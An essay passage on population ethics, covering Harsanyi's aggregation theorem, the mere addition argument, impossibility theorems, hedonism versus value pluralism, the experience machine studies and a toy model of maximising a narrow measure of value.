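According to Mongin (1994), Sen still thought that utilitarianism needed a derivation from axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, took up a hint of Sen's. They start with someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of individual utilities, and show that any social observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This brings the theorem closer to utilitarianism, but it starts from a sum that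 a prioritarian wouldn't accept. In another response, described by Karni and Weymark (2024), the social observer's choices reveal how she compares one person's utility with another's. But observers with different values would make different choices, so we learn what weights an observer gives to people, not how much welfare those people have.

### The mere addition argument

Derek Parfit's mere addition argument directly concerns populations of different sizes and doesn't involve risk. Ten people each have a welfare of 10. We add ten more people, each at 2, who affect nobody else, and then redistribute so that all twenty are at 7. The table also includes *A* × √*n* and a simple prioritarian view that adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare.

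| Population | Total | Average | *A* × √*n* | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10 | 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Ten at 10 and ten at 2 | 120 | 6 | 26.8 | 45.8 |
| Twenty at 7 | 140 | 7 | 31.3 | 52.9 |

The redistribution takes 3 points from each of the original ten people and gives 5 to each newcomer. It raises the total and the average and makes everyone equal, so it is an improvement on almost every theory. Someone who values a high average can object only to the first step, adding the newcomers. But the newcomers have worthwhile lives, and their arrival leaves no one else worse off. If the first step doesn't make things worse and the second makes them better, then twenty people at 7 are better than ten at 10. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to an enormous population of lives barely worth living.

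This is a powerful argument against the average view and *A* × √*n*, but it supports every view on which each worthwhile life adds something and equalising gains are good, not only the total view. According to the prioritarian view, for example, both steps are improvements too. The argument also assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

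The 2012 critic distrusted the argument because it needs so many steps. Somewhere in the sequence the last opera disappears, and later the last football match and the last copy of *The Lord of the Rings*. We would have to be nearly certain that every one of these losses was worth it. If there were a thousand steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being an improvement, the chance that they all were would be only about 37 per cent. But the steps are not independent, because they all have the same structure. If the reasoning is sound at one step, it is probably sound at the next, unless something new happens there.

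Some philosophers reject trade-offs that take lives below a certain threshold. James Griffin put the threshold where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish anything beyond staying alive. On this view, no number of lives below the threshold is better than a population above it. Suppose the threshold is a welfare level of 5, and we start with twenty people at 7. Adding twenty more at 1 and then bringing all forty to 4.5 would raise the total from 140 to 180, but Griffin would say that the original population was better.

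Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, agrees with Griffin's ranking but points out that it doesn't show which step to reject. Adding the twenty people at 1 still harms nobody, and once they exist, bringing everyone to 4.5 lowers the original twenty by 2.5 points each and raises the added twenty by 3.5 each.

Rendall illustrates the problem with a man called Robinson, who lives alone and has a very good life. Suppose we add a million sweatshop workers whose lives are just worth living. If Robinson gives up his life and joins them at work, everyone can have heating, a padded chair and a radio. Rendall thinks one life like Robinson's is better than any number of lives in a heated sweatshop. But he also thinks that once the workers exist, it would be very wrong to leave them in the cold for Robinson's sake.

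A person choosing for herself could reasonably refuse a similar trade. If her life would be seventy good years followed by seventy million years in an unheated sweatshop, she could keep the good years rather than give them up for a radio and a padded chair in the sweatshop. But the workers never had the good years, and they might tell Robinson that these are the only lives they have.

Rendall concludes that adding the workers makes the world worse, because their presence creates an inequality that makes it better to move to an outcome worse than the original one. This conclusion blocks the argument and follows from his other judgements if "better than" is transitive, but his explanation for it is less convincing. If the workers lived on a planet that Robinson could never reach or hear of, nobody would ever have to decide whether to redistribute, and it would be hard to say what was bad about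 their existence. A precise threshold also has the strange result that a single life at 5 would be better than a billion at 4.99.

### Separability and the ancient Egyptians

Marcus Fleming worked out a third argument in 1952, which Harsanyi later endorsed. It relies on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. We take a small benefit to Ann as our unit. We then find a benefit to Bob that would be equally valuable, then a further benefit to him of the same value, and so on. Given separability, these equivalences don't depend on how Cat is doing. Once we have divided everyone's holdings into units of equal moral value, we can move all the units to one person without changing how good the outcome is. If Ann has three units, Bob four and Cat two, that is as good as Ann having nine and the others none. The better of two outcomes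 is therefore the one with more units in total.

This is addition without any mention of risk. But the units measure how much benefits matter morally, and a prioritarian can define them so that a benefit contains more units when it goes to someone badly off. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of people, as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does.

Separability becomes an objection to the average view if we extend it to choices about who will exist. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace this "Egyptology" objection to Jeff McMahan. Suppose a couple could have a child with a lifetime welfare of 40, who would not affect anybody else. If everyone who has ever lived has had an average welfare of 39, the child would raise the average. If archaeologists then discovered that the ancient Egyptians lived much better than we thought, and the true average is 41, the child would lower it. On the average view, the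 couple would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have the child.

Supporters of the average view can't avoid this by ignoring the dead, because they count everyone who ever lives so that killing unhappy people doesn't count as an improvement. On *A* × √*n*, adding a person is an improvement only if their welfare is above about half the average. A child with a welfare of 40 would therefore count as an improvement in either case, but a child at 20 would raise the same problem.

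The objection is convincing about Egyptians, but separability may not hold for every value. If variety matters, a new life may add less when there have already been many just like it. Someone who cares about equality will think it matters how well off other people are, but she still has to explain why people who died four thousand years ago should make a difference.

The agreement that Tarsney and Thomas found between views with and without separability arises when the unaffected background population is large enough. Many non-additive views then rank our options almost as some additive view does. The average view shows how this works. Suppose there are *N* people with an average welfare of *b* whom we can't affect, and we add *m* people whose welfare adds up to *T*. The average changes by

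(*T* − *mb*) / (*N* + *m*).

If *N* is much larger than *m*, the denominator is about the same whatever we do. We should then choose the option with the highest *T* − *mb*, which is also the best option on a critical-level view with a critical level of *b*.

For example, we might be able to create either ten people at 60 or a thousand at 15. With nobody else in the world, the average view favours the ten. With a background of a billion people at 10, it favours the thousand, because 1,000 × 5 is more than 10 × 50. The total view also favours the thousand, since their total is 15,000 and the ten's is 600. But if the thousand were at 9 instead, the average view would count adding them as a loss, while the total view would still count it as a large gain. The two views agree about every addition only if the background average is near zero.

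Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter, since it includes everyone who lived in the past and perhaps animals. If they are right, someone who rejects the total view may still have to accept some of its most striking implications, such as giving enormous weight to the number of people who could live in the future. But she would accept them for a different reason, and these implications would depend on how well the background population lives.

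A cruder argument for the total also appeals to large numbers. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might think the total view should dominate as populations grow, even if she thinks it unlikely, because the value it assigns to outcomes gets so much larger. The 2012 critic replied that different theories have no common scale. If size alone decided the matter, a theory that multiplied total utility by the population would beat the total view.

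He suggested giving each theory's worst available outcome 0 and its best 1, and then adding the scores. Suppose we could choose an empty world, ten people at 100, a quadrillion people at 1 or ten trillion people at 60. The average and total views each give the last option 0.6, for a combined score of 1.2. The other two populations score only slightly above 1, so the compromise ranks highest. The scores depend on which options are available, so this is not a satisfactory general method, but it shows that the total view doesn't automatically decide the choice.

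### Impossibility theorems

Every alternative to the total view seems to solve one problem by creating another. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that, given certain plausible principles, no theory can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, proves a theorem of the same kind, which is short enough to follow step by step. He shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of these conditions:

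- Adding people with good lives is always at least as good as adding people with bad lives, however many there are of each.
- There is some population of good lives, and some low but positive level of welfare, such that no number of lives at that level would be better.
- If the same people share the same total equally instead of unequally, the result is at least as good.
- If everyone in a population is equally well off, raising them all by the same amount makes things better.
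- Very small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Starting with any population of good lives, we can improve those lives enough to make up for adding one person with a welfare of zero.

The first condition rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. It implies that adding one person with welfare +0.001 is at least as good as adding a thousand at −0.001, and that adding a thousand at +0.001 is at least as good as adding one at −0.001. If value doesn't jump suddenly as these amounts shrink to zero, then adding one person at zero is exactly as good as adding a thousand at zero.

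Now take ten people at 10. By the last condition, some improvement in their lives would make up for adding one person at zero. Suppose raising them to 12 is enough. We can then add more people at zero without making any difference, until there are 12,000 people. Sharing their total welfare of 120 equally gives each person 0.01, and this is at least as good. Raising everyone to 0.02 makes it better, so 12,000 people at 0.02 are better than ten people at 10. The same reasoning works for any population and any level above zero, which contradicts the condition that was meant to rule out the Repugnant Conclusion.

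Sakamoto shows that the other five conditions are consistent if we drop the last one. His example adds two numbers. The first rises with total welfare but can never exceed a fixed limit. The second is a version of the geometric mean, which is 10 for ten people with a welfare of 10 but falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. If the first number can't rise by as much as 10, no benefit to those ten people could make up for adding one person whose life is neutral. Sakamoto doesn't regard this as an acceptable solution.

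The total view satisfies every condition except the one that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. If that conclusion is less bad than the alternatives, the theorem supports the total view. In a 2021 joint statement, as Sakamoto summarises it, Stéphane Zuber and other population ethicists argued that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be the sole or main aim in the search for an acceptable theory. This means we shouldn't reject a theory just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is no reason to think the total view is true. Some prioritarian views satisfy the same five conditions as the total view, so the theorem doesn't support the total view over them.

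### Unbounded totals

Some of the principles behind these arguments conflict with the total view when there is no limit to how many people there could be. Suppose a prospect gives a one-half chance of a total welfare of 2, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite, even though the actual total is certain to be finite.

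A planner who maximises expected total welfare faces this prospect, and somebody offers to tell her how it will turn out. Whatever she learns, the result will be finite, so she will then be willing to give up 100 units for a fresh draw with the same probabilities. If she expects that offer, she knows that learning the result will leave her with a fresh draw minus 100 units, which is worse than what she has now. She would therefore give up 50 units not to be told, even though the information is true and free. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2021 that this is irrational and that the fault lies in a utility function with no upper limit. Philosophers use the same sort of argument to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi relied.

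A defender of the total view can keep its ranking of outcomes and change how she deals with risk. For example, she could maximise the expected value of *T*/(*T* + 1,000), where *T* is total welfare and is never negative. A larger total is still always better, but the value can't exceed 1. But her choices then depend on people she can't affect. Suppose she can either add 500 units for certain or take an even chance of adding 1,100 or nothing. If the world contains nothing else of value, she will choose the 500. If the ancient Egyptians and everyone else already account for a million units, she will take the gamble. This is the Egyptology objection again, and a main attraction of the total view was that it avoided this objection.

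In 2021 Zachary Goodsell proved a more general result. He showed that three principles, together with one weak further assumption, are inconsistent if there is no limit to the size of the population. The first is that a prospect is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The second is that it makes no difference who has which life. The third, which is related to Harsanyi's Pareto premise, is that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing, and the same chances of each level of welfare, in both. Russell later showed that the first two also conflict with separability.

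It is hard to see how we could be completely certain of some limit on how many people our actions could affect, so it is hard to defend the reply that nobody will ever face a prospect with no upper limit. A better reply is to accept the principles only for finite cases, where theorems in favour of adding up still hold. We then need a reason for accepting them only there, since their appeal doesn't seem to depend on the number of possibilities. These results don't support any rival theory, because most impartial theories rely on some of the same principles.

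### From a ranking to a basic value

Even if all these difficulties had answers and one of the theorems established the total view, the theorem wouldn't explain why populations with higher totals are better, because someone who values each individual's welfare separately can accept the same ranking.

A ranking of populations can be indirect evidence that a value is basic. If better populations always had higher total welfare, the simplest explanation might be that the total itself matters. But the claim that each person's welfare matters equally is just as simple, and it explains the ranking without treating the sum as a further good.

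Harsanyi's own premises fit the second explanation better. He presented the Pareto premise as a form of individualism that excludes the separate interests of a "superindividual state", and he defended separability in the same way. If we accept his theorem for his reasons, we start with what is good for Ann and for Bob, and derive the sum from that.

Mere addition provides the strongest argument for an impersonal value. Creating ten extra people at welfare level 2 isn't better for the ten who already exist, and many philosophers deny that it is better for the newcomers than never existing. Someone who accepts both points and still thinks the addition is an improvement must think that something is good apart from benefits to particular people. But the newcomers' lives, each worth having, could be what is good, rather than the total, which rises because there are more of those lives.

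## Whether value is complex

The arguments for adding welfare up assume that we can give each life a number, but they don't establish what the number measures. Hedonists think it measures the surplus of pleasure over pain. Pluralists think that many things are good in themselves, and that a life or a world can therefore be full of pleasure and still lack much of what matters.

G. E. Moore defended a pluralist form of utilitarianism, known as ideal utilitarianism, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He agreed with Bentham and Sidgwick that we should do whatever has the best results, but he thought the greatest goods were affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. William Frankena later compiled a much longer list of things people have considered good in themselves, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, freedom and adventure.

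A long list of goods doesn't prove that value is complex, because some items may owe their value to others. In a survey of theories of value, Hurka suggests that a loving relationship may be a great good because it combines enjoyment, deep knowledge of another person, long-term goals and virtue. He also finds a common structure in knowledge and achievement, since each involves a match between a mind and the world. But he doubts that anyone can unify the whole list. Someone with an intricate plan to hurt people may reason as well as someone with a plan to help them, so virtue can't simply be a kind of rationality. And pain seems bad even when it doesn't interfere with any other good.

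Moore also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have separately. Hurka finds the same principle in John Stuart Mill's account of higher pleasures. As Hurka interprets Mill, reading poetry without enjoyment is worth little, and so is mere pleasure, but enjoying poetry is worth a great deal. If that is right, we can't work out how good a life is by valuing each part of it separately and adding up the results, though we might still be able to add up the values of whole lives.

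Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, goes further in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that a future could lose nearly all its value if the minds that shaped it lacked just one component of human values. One of his examples is boredom, our wish not to do the same thing repeatedly. A mind that shared all our other values might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Another might want to feel that it had helped a friend, without caring whether it had helped anybody. He also argues, in *In Praise of Boredom*, that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness alone would remove most of the future's expected value.

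Value could be complex without being fragile in this way. Suppose a future has four goods, each at level 10. Losing one good reduces the future's value from 40 to 30 if that value is the sum of the goods, but from 10,000 to zero if it is their product. Consciousness plausibly works like a factor in a product, since knowledge and beauty seem worth little if nobody experiences anything. Boredom doesn't, since a man who happily plays the same record every evening has a less varied life than most people, but not a worthless one. Yudkowsky's repetitive future is so bad because the mind in charge gives up everything else, including friendship, curiosity and discovery, for one experience. Much of the damage therefore comes from how single-mindedly it pursues what it still values.

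### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates your brain to give you any experiences you like. While connected, you believe they are real. Most people say they would not plug in, even for a lifetime of wonderful experiences, and Nozick concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. If he is right, hedonism is an incomplete account of what we value.

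Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that a better explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

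If people valued reality as much as their answers to Nozick suggest, many more of the Monaco group should have left. De Brigard thinks they valued the life they were used to, whether or not it was real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he suggests that risk aversion may also influence such choices.

These numbers are imprecise because the groups were small. If the three groups were the same size, each had 24 people, and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The reversed choice also differs from the original because leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know. In experiments published in 2011, Smith found that this difference may make status quo bias look stronger than it is. But attachment to simulated friends is hardly a desire for contact with reality, so it doesn't support Nozick's explanation.

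Weijers later asked 82 people what a man called Boris should do for his own sake, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine, as Rowland reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. The restriction to Boris's own sake matters because someone might refuse to plug in out of duty to her family, while believing that the machine would be better for her. A pluralist about welfare needs people to judge that life in the machine would be worse for the person in it.

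These results weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't support hedonism either. If only experience matters and the machine offers better experiences, Boris should choose the machine, but 45.5 per cent of the participants said he should choose real life. About three of De Brigard's students preferred even a real prison to a pleasant simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also considers the objection that philosophers' judgements should count for more than survey participants' because philosophers have relevant expertise. Perhaps they should, but studying philosophy may not stop people from preferring the life they are used to.

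### Choosing something other than happiness

Some people prefer other things to pleasure in real life, as well as in thought experiments about an imaginary machine. Hurka mentions Freud, who refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. Such choices may be fairly common. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described everyday decisions to 2,699 people. These were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time.

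When the answers differed, they usually differed in the same direction. The table shows the Cornell students' answers to five of the questions, leaving out students who expected both options to make them equally happy.

| Decision | Would choose the option they expected to make them happier | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 5%, split almost evenly |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% expected to be happier visiting but would save the money; 5% the reverse |
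| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the income; 1% the reverse |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 22% expected to be happier at the sociable college but would choose the selective one; 3% the reverse |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career; 3% the reverse |

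Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit to check their method, because they had tried to make enjoyment the only thing at stake. They also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status best explained the choices that expected happiness did not. But a person's own happiness was by far the best single predictor.

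A hedonist can explain some of these exceptions. About half the students who answered both questions had to predict how they would feel in the few minutes after choosing. Someone who expects to feel better just after choosing her passion may still expect the practical career to make her happier later. When Denver patients judged which option would make them more satisfied with life, only 11 per cent of their answers conflicted with their choices. A hedonist can also approve of giving up some of her own happiness for her family's.

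Choosing something does not show that it is good in itself. In all seven decisions between more money and something else, more people chose the money than thought it would make them happier, yet hardly anyone thinks that money is good in itself. Earlier experiments by the psychologist Christopher Hsee suggest that when we choose, we may give too much weight to amounts we can count and too little to how things will feel. Purpose and control over one's life are better candidates for goods besides happiness. The study shows that people take them into account, but it does not show that they should.

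### The hedonist reply

Hedonists accept that people want knowledge, friendship and achievement for their own sakes. But Sidgwick thought that when we reflect calmly, we can justify pursuing such things only by the happiness they bring to someone. He also observed that people are often happier when they don't aim at happiness all the time, so a hedonist can encourage a scientist to care about the truth for its own sake.

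Roger Crisp suggests that achievement seems good in itself because communities gain a great deal from admiring people who do difficult and useful things. We would probably have come to admire achievement even if it had no value apart from enjoyment. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evidence of status quo bias to defend hedonism against Nozick. They too think a belief's usefulness can explain why we hold it without making it true.

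This kind of explanation seems to apply to pleasure and pain as well. Animals that enjoyed food and hated injury were more likely to survive, so evolution would have given us those feelings whether or not they mattered morally. A hedonist can answer that we learn pain is bad by feeling it, and don't need a theory. This is a good answer, but it supports only the claim that pain is bad, not the claim that knowledge and friendship have no value of their own.

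Hedonism also has trouble with pleasures that seem to make things worse. Hurka's example is a torturer who enjoys his victim's pain. Hedonism implies that his enjoying it is better than his feeling nothing, which in turn is better than his being upset by it. A hedonist can say that we disapprove because people who enjoy cruelty are likely to be cruel again. But even if the torturer were about to die, his enjoyment would not seem to improve anything.

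### Replacing people with creatures that want less

If pleasure or satisfied desire is all that makes a life good, we might get more of it from creatures that are easier to please than we are. In 2013 Ghatanathoah used this possibility to attack the total view, with a version of the mere addition argument in which the added creatures are mice.

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. We raise each of them to 11 and add a thousand mice, whose lives contain slightly more pleasure than pain, with a welfare of 0.1 each. The total goes from 100 to 210. We then redistribute welfare so that all 1,010 creatures have 0.25, which raises the total to 252.5. An asteroid approaches, and we can save either the people or the mice. The mice have a total welfare of 250 and the people have 2.5, so on the total view, we should save the mice. That view also implies that the remaining world, which has no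 love, curiosity or morality in it, is better than the one we started with, which had ten excellent human lives.

Earlier critics of mere addition objected that the last opera would disappear at some point in the process. Ghatanathoah found this unconvincing when all the newcomers were human, because a vast population might still have operas but hear them very rarely. But mice have no use for opera, and keeping anyone who does would be an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

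Ghatanathoah made the same argument using sociopaths, who have no sympathy for others, and creatures that want nothing except to make paperclips. Each paperclip maker wants clips of a different size and colour, so none benefits from another's clips. A hedonist has to count the mice but can ignore the paperclip makers if they feel nothing. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what we want has to count the paperclip makers too, unless she counts only desires about a creature's own life. The usual reason for that restriction, as Hurka describes it, is that my life doesn't go better just because I want there to be life on Mars and there is.

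The restriction doesn't exclude another of Ghatanathoah's examples, a being whose only desire is to live for exactly one second. Anyone who created such a being and killed it after exactly one second would have satisfied all its desires.

One critic objected that the total view doesn't imply that we should replace people with mice unless mice produce more welfare from the same resources. The critic guessed that a happy person is worth about 100,000 happy mice, and later raised the figure to a million. If the resources that support one person could support 10,000 mice, the total view would favour people by a wide margin on either estimate. It would favour the mice only if a person were worth fewer than 10,000 of them.

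Ghatanathoah replied that pleasing mice takes few resources. Anyone who rates human goods that highly apparently must also accept great harm to animals for fairly small human gains. The critic is right that the total view may never give us reason in practice to create a world of mice. But on that view such a world is still better than ours if it has enough mice, and we should be replaced with mice if pleasing them came to take few enough resources.

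### Ideal consequentialism and its critics

Ghatanathoah's remedy is to value which creatures exist separately from how well they live. When we decide whom to create, we should favour creatures who care about things like love, knowledge and fairness. Once a creature exists, however, its welfare matters whatever it cares about. Ghatanathoah called this ideal consequentialism because it resembles Moore's theory. It doesn't require us to force human values on anybody. For example, reading essays to a chimpanzee doesn't promote knowledge, because the chimpanzee doesn't want to know.

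Ideal consequentialism gives absolute priority to having moral creatures in the world, as long as they and everyone else have positive welfare overall. This implies that a village of people with worthwhile lives is better than a galaxy full of paperclip makers. The priority is harder to accept in the case of the sociopaths, where it also ranks some possible human beings below others because of their values, however happy and harmless they would be.

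The critic who defended the total view doubted that extra values would help. If we can say how much love is worth a given amount of knowledge, we can measure both on one scale, and we are back to something like utilitarianism. If we can't, we will face choices where we can't say which option is better.

We can accept the first point without giving up pluralism, because a single scale can measure many different goods. Another commenter imagined somebody who values a one-gram steel paperclip at 1 and a one-ton steel sculpture at a billion. A ton of steel makes a million paperclips, worth a million in all, so she will always make the sculpture if she has enough steel, even though paperclips are simpler and she values both on the same scale.

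The critic also restated the mere addition argument with several goods at once. Suppose ten people each have 10 units of love, 10 of knowledge and 10 of pleasure. First we raise them to 11 units of each good and add ten more people with 2 units of each. Then we bring all twenty to 7 units of each. Both steps seem as harmless as they did when welfare was a single quantity, and repeating them leads to a vast number of lives with very little love, knowledge or pleasure. So having several goods instead of one does not by itself block the Repugnant Conclusion.

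Ghatanathoah replied that we can block it if we refuse to let any quantity of one good make up for the loss of another, as with the priority for moral creatures. But critics found the results of that priority absurd. It seems to imply that one person whose life is barely worth living is better than a trillion happy mice. If it held whatever happened to animals, creating that person could also justify torturing any number of dolphins.

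To avoid condoning the torture, Ghatanathoah gave animal suffering more weight than animal happiness. On this view, people with a total welfare of 50 are better than animals with a total of 100, but it would be bad to create those people if that also meant creating animals with a total of −75. If no people can be created, a population of animals can still be good when some have a total of 100 and others have −75, because the sum is positive.

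The critic pointed out that these rules seem to make distant animals relevant, which is the problem of the ancient Egyptians again. Suppose we can create one person only if some animals suffer, with a total welfare of −50. If there are no other animals, the rules forbid it. If happy animals in a remote part of the universe have a total welfare of 100, animal welfare overall is still positive and the rules seem to allow it, although we have done nothing for those animals.

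Ghatanathoah denied that it was right to inflict such harm on animals for the sake of a moderately happy person, but saw nothing wrong with never creating happy animals. That answers the critic if the suffering animals already exist. If we would have to create them along with the person, the distant animals still seem to make a difference.

### How several goods combine

Pluralists need to explain how different goods determine what is better overall. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz (2023) begin with Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better in some respect and at least as good in every other.

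The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that even Strong Pareto is false, because too much pleasure can unbalance a life. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. Chang thinks the second might be worse. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if balance matters, it is a further respect in which lives can be better or worse. We could, for example, score balance as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. The first life then gets 0 and the second gets −100. The second is better for pleasure but worse for balance, so Strong Pareto doesn't rank them.

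Balance can also matter without being a separate good. If we add the square roots of the scores, a life with 49 for pleasure and 49 for meaning gets 14, while a life with 100 for pleasure and 0 for meaning gets 10, even though its raw scores have the higher sum. More pleasure always helps, but it helps less when a life already has a lot of it.

Strong Pareto risks being impossible to refute, since whenever an apparent improvement makes things worse, we can invent another respect to explain why. Hedden and Muñoz limit this by requiring each dimension to be a genuine and distinct way of being good. One sign that two dimensions are distinct is that we can regret what we gave up even though what we chose was no worse. A hedonist who swaps a long mild pleasure for a short intense one of equal value has lost nothing she cares about. Someone who gives up a friendship to finish a great book has lost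 something she cares about, even if the book was worth exactly as much. Chappell used the same kind of regret to argue that separate people have separate value. This regret also explains why love and knowledge remain distinct goods even when we put them on one scale.

Sometimes we can't put two goods on one scale. A life as a philosophy professor may be neither better nor worse than a life as a journalist, without the two being equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other, and often it doesn't. Hedden and Muñoz use an example from Caspar Hare to show why we can't just ignore such comparisons and decide on the basis of those we can make. In the table, a plus sign marks a slightly better version of the same career.

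| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Journalist | Professor+ | Professor |
| Bob | Professor | Journalist | Professor+ |
| Cat | Professor+ | Professor | Journalist |

Only Cat's lives in A and B are comparable, and she does better in A. Only Ann's lives in B and C are comparable, and she does better in B. Only Bob's lives in C and A are comparable, and he does better in C. If we ignored everyone else each time, A would be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that being unable to compare two options in some respect may itself be a reason to think neither is better overall. If welfare is like this, we can't rank the totals of some pairs of populations.

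### Totalling a complex good

Love and knowledge might make a life better for the person who lives it, or they might make the world better without being good for anyone in particular. If they are part of welfare, a pluralist can add up everybody's welfare just as a hedonist does, and Hurka notes that some philosophers who reject hedonism have done so. Such a pluralist will disagree with a hedonist about how much welfare the people and the mice have, but will not object to adding it up. The complexity of value is therefore an objection to a narrow account of welfare, but not by itself to adding up welfare.

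Complexity is a problem for the total view if some goods are not part of anyone's welfare. Equality and variety seem to be such goods, as does the existence of moral creatures, which Ghatanathoah values. If so, even a complete account of how well each life goes would leave out something valuable. We could include these goods in a larger sum, but that sum would no longer be total utility.

In *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015), Nebel argues that someone who adds up a complex good can also reject the Repugnant Conclusion. The usual argument for that conclusion assumes that an excellent life is better than a poor one by some finite multiple. If it is a hundred times better, a population with more than a hundred poor lives for each excellent one has a higher total. But if welfare has several dimensions, there may be no such multiple.

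Nebel uses a simple model in which each life has two scores, (*i*, *t*), where *i* measures the important things in life and *t* the trivial ones. We total each score separately. The population with the higher total of important things is better, and the trivial things only break ties. For example, ten people at (5, 20) have a total of (50, 200). A quadrillion lives at (0, 1), with some mild pleasure and nothing else, have a total of (0, 1 quadrillion). The ten are better on this model, and adding more mild lives to the quadrillion wouldn't change that, because their total of important things would still be zero.

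Nebel supports this view with an example from J. M. E. McTaggart, who imagined an oyster-like creature with almost no consciousness and a little more pleasure than pain. McTaggart accepted that if the creature lived long enough, its life would be better than a million years of knowledge, love and virtue. Most of us would refuse to swap the million years for any number of years as an oyster, and we would refuse for our own sakes, not for the good of the world.

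If McTaggart were right, the Repugnant Conclusion would be hard to avoid. A population of sufficiently long-lived oysters would be better than an equally large population of people with excellent lives, because each oyster would be better off than each person. A much larger number of short-lived oysters might then be better than the long-lived ones. Nebel finds this last step easy to accept, since the oysters could, for example, divide like amoebas, so that each life was short but many more oysters had the same simple pleasure. He therefore thinks we should reject McTaggart's claim about a single life.

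Once we know how good each life is, we can total lives in this way without having to total the goods within each one. Nebel imagines dividing the goods in McTaggart's excellent life among different people, so that one has only knowledge, another only love, and so on. It isn't clear that any of them would have a better life than a very long-lived oyster. A life may be excellent because of how its goods combine, as Moore's principle about wholes suggests.

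The model is only a partial answer to the critic who said that adding dimensions can't block the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel measures the important things in whole units, so a life has either none of them or at least one unit. If people could have as little as a thousandth of a unit of love or knowledge, 50,001 people with that much each would have 50.001 units in total, more than the ten excellent lives have. To prevent this, Nebel needs either a threshold below which love or knowledge counts as none, or a reason why the important things don't come in such small amounts.

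Giving some goods absolute priority over others also has a drawback. Hurka points out that if virtue had infinite value compared with pleasure, a virtuous person in constant agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and would be worse off if she were slightly less virtuous and ecstatically happy. Nebel could respond by counting agony among the important things, and he later proposes a less strict ordering than the one in his simple model.

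But as long as mice have none of the important things, the simple model ranks one person with a single unit of those things above a trillion happy mice. Anyone who finds that absurd must accept that enough mouse pleasure can outweigh one human life. Enough mice can then outweigh all human lives, unless each additional mouse adds less value than the one before, as on variable-value views.

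## How maximising a narrow measure loses what it leaves out

Suppose a planner has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and knowledge, and each unit produces one unit of either. She can measure pleasure, *x*, but not knowledge, *y*. The true value of what she produces is √(*xy*), so each is worth little without the other.

She does best by producing 50 units of each, for a value of 50. If she tries to raise pleasure, the only number she can see, she loses very little at first. With 60 units of pleasure and 40 of knowledge, the value is 49.0. At 80 and 20 it is 40, at 95 and 5 it is 21.8, and when she produces only pleasure it is 0. The first ten extra units of pleasure lower the value by about one point, and the last five lower it by nearly 22.

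At an even split, one more unit of pleasure is worth almost exactly as much as the unit of knowledge it replaces. But the scarcer knowledge becomes, the more each remaining unit matters. After the planner moves *d* units from knowledge to pleasure, the value is √(2,500 − *d*²), which hardly changes while *d* is small and drops steeply as *d* approaches 50. Stopping early would avoid most of the loss, but she can't tell from the amount of pleasure where to stop.

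### How far one good can replace another

The damage is this bad because, under √(*xy*), no amount of pleasure makes up for a complete lack of knowledge. The table compares this formula with two others for the true value. The formulas use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Pleasure, knowledge | √(*xy*) | √*x* + √*y* | *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 100 |
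| 60, 40 | 49.0 | 14.1 | 100 |
| 80, 20 | 40 | 13.4 | 100 |
| 95, 5 | 21.8 | 12.0 | 100 |
| 100, 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

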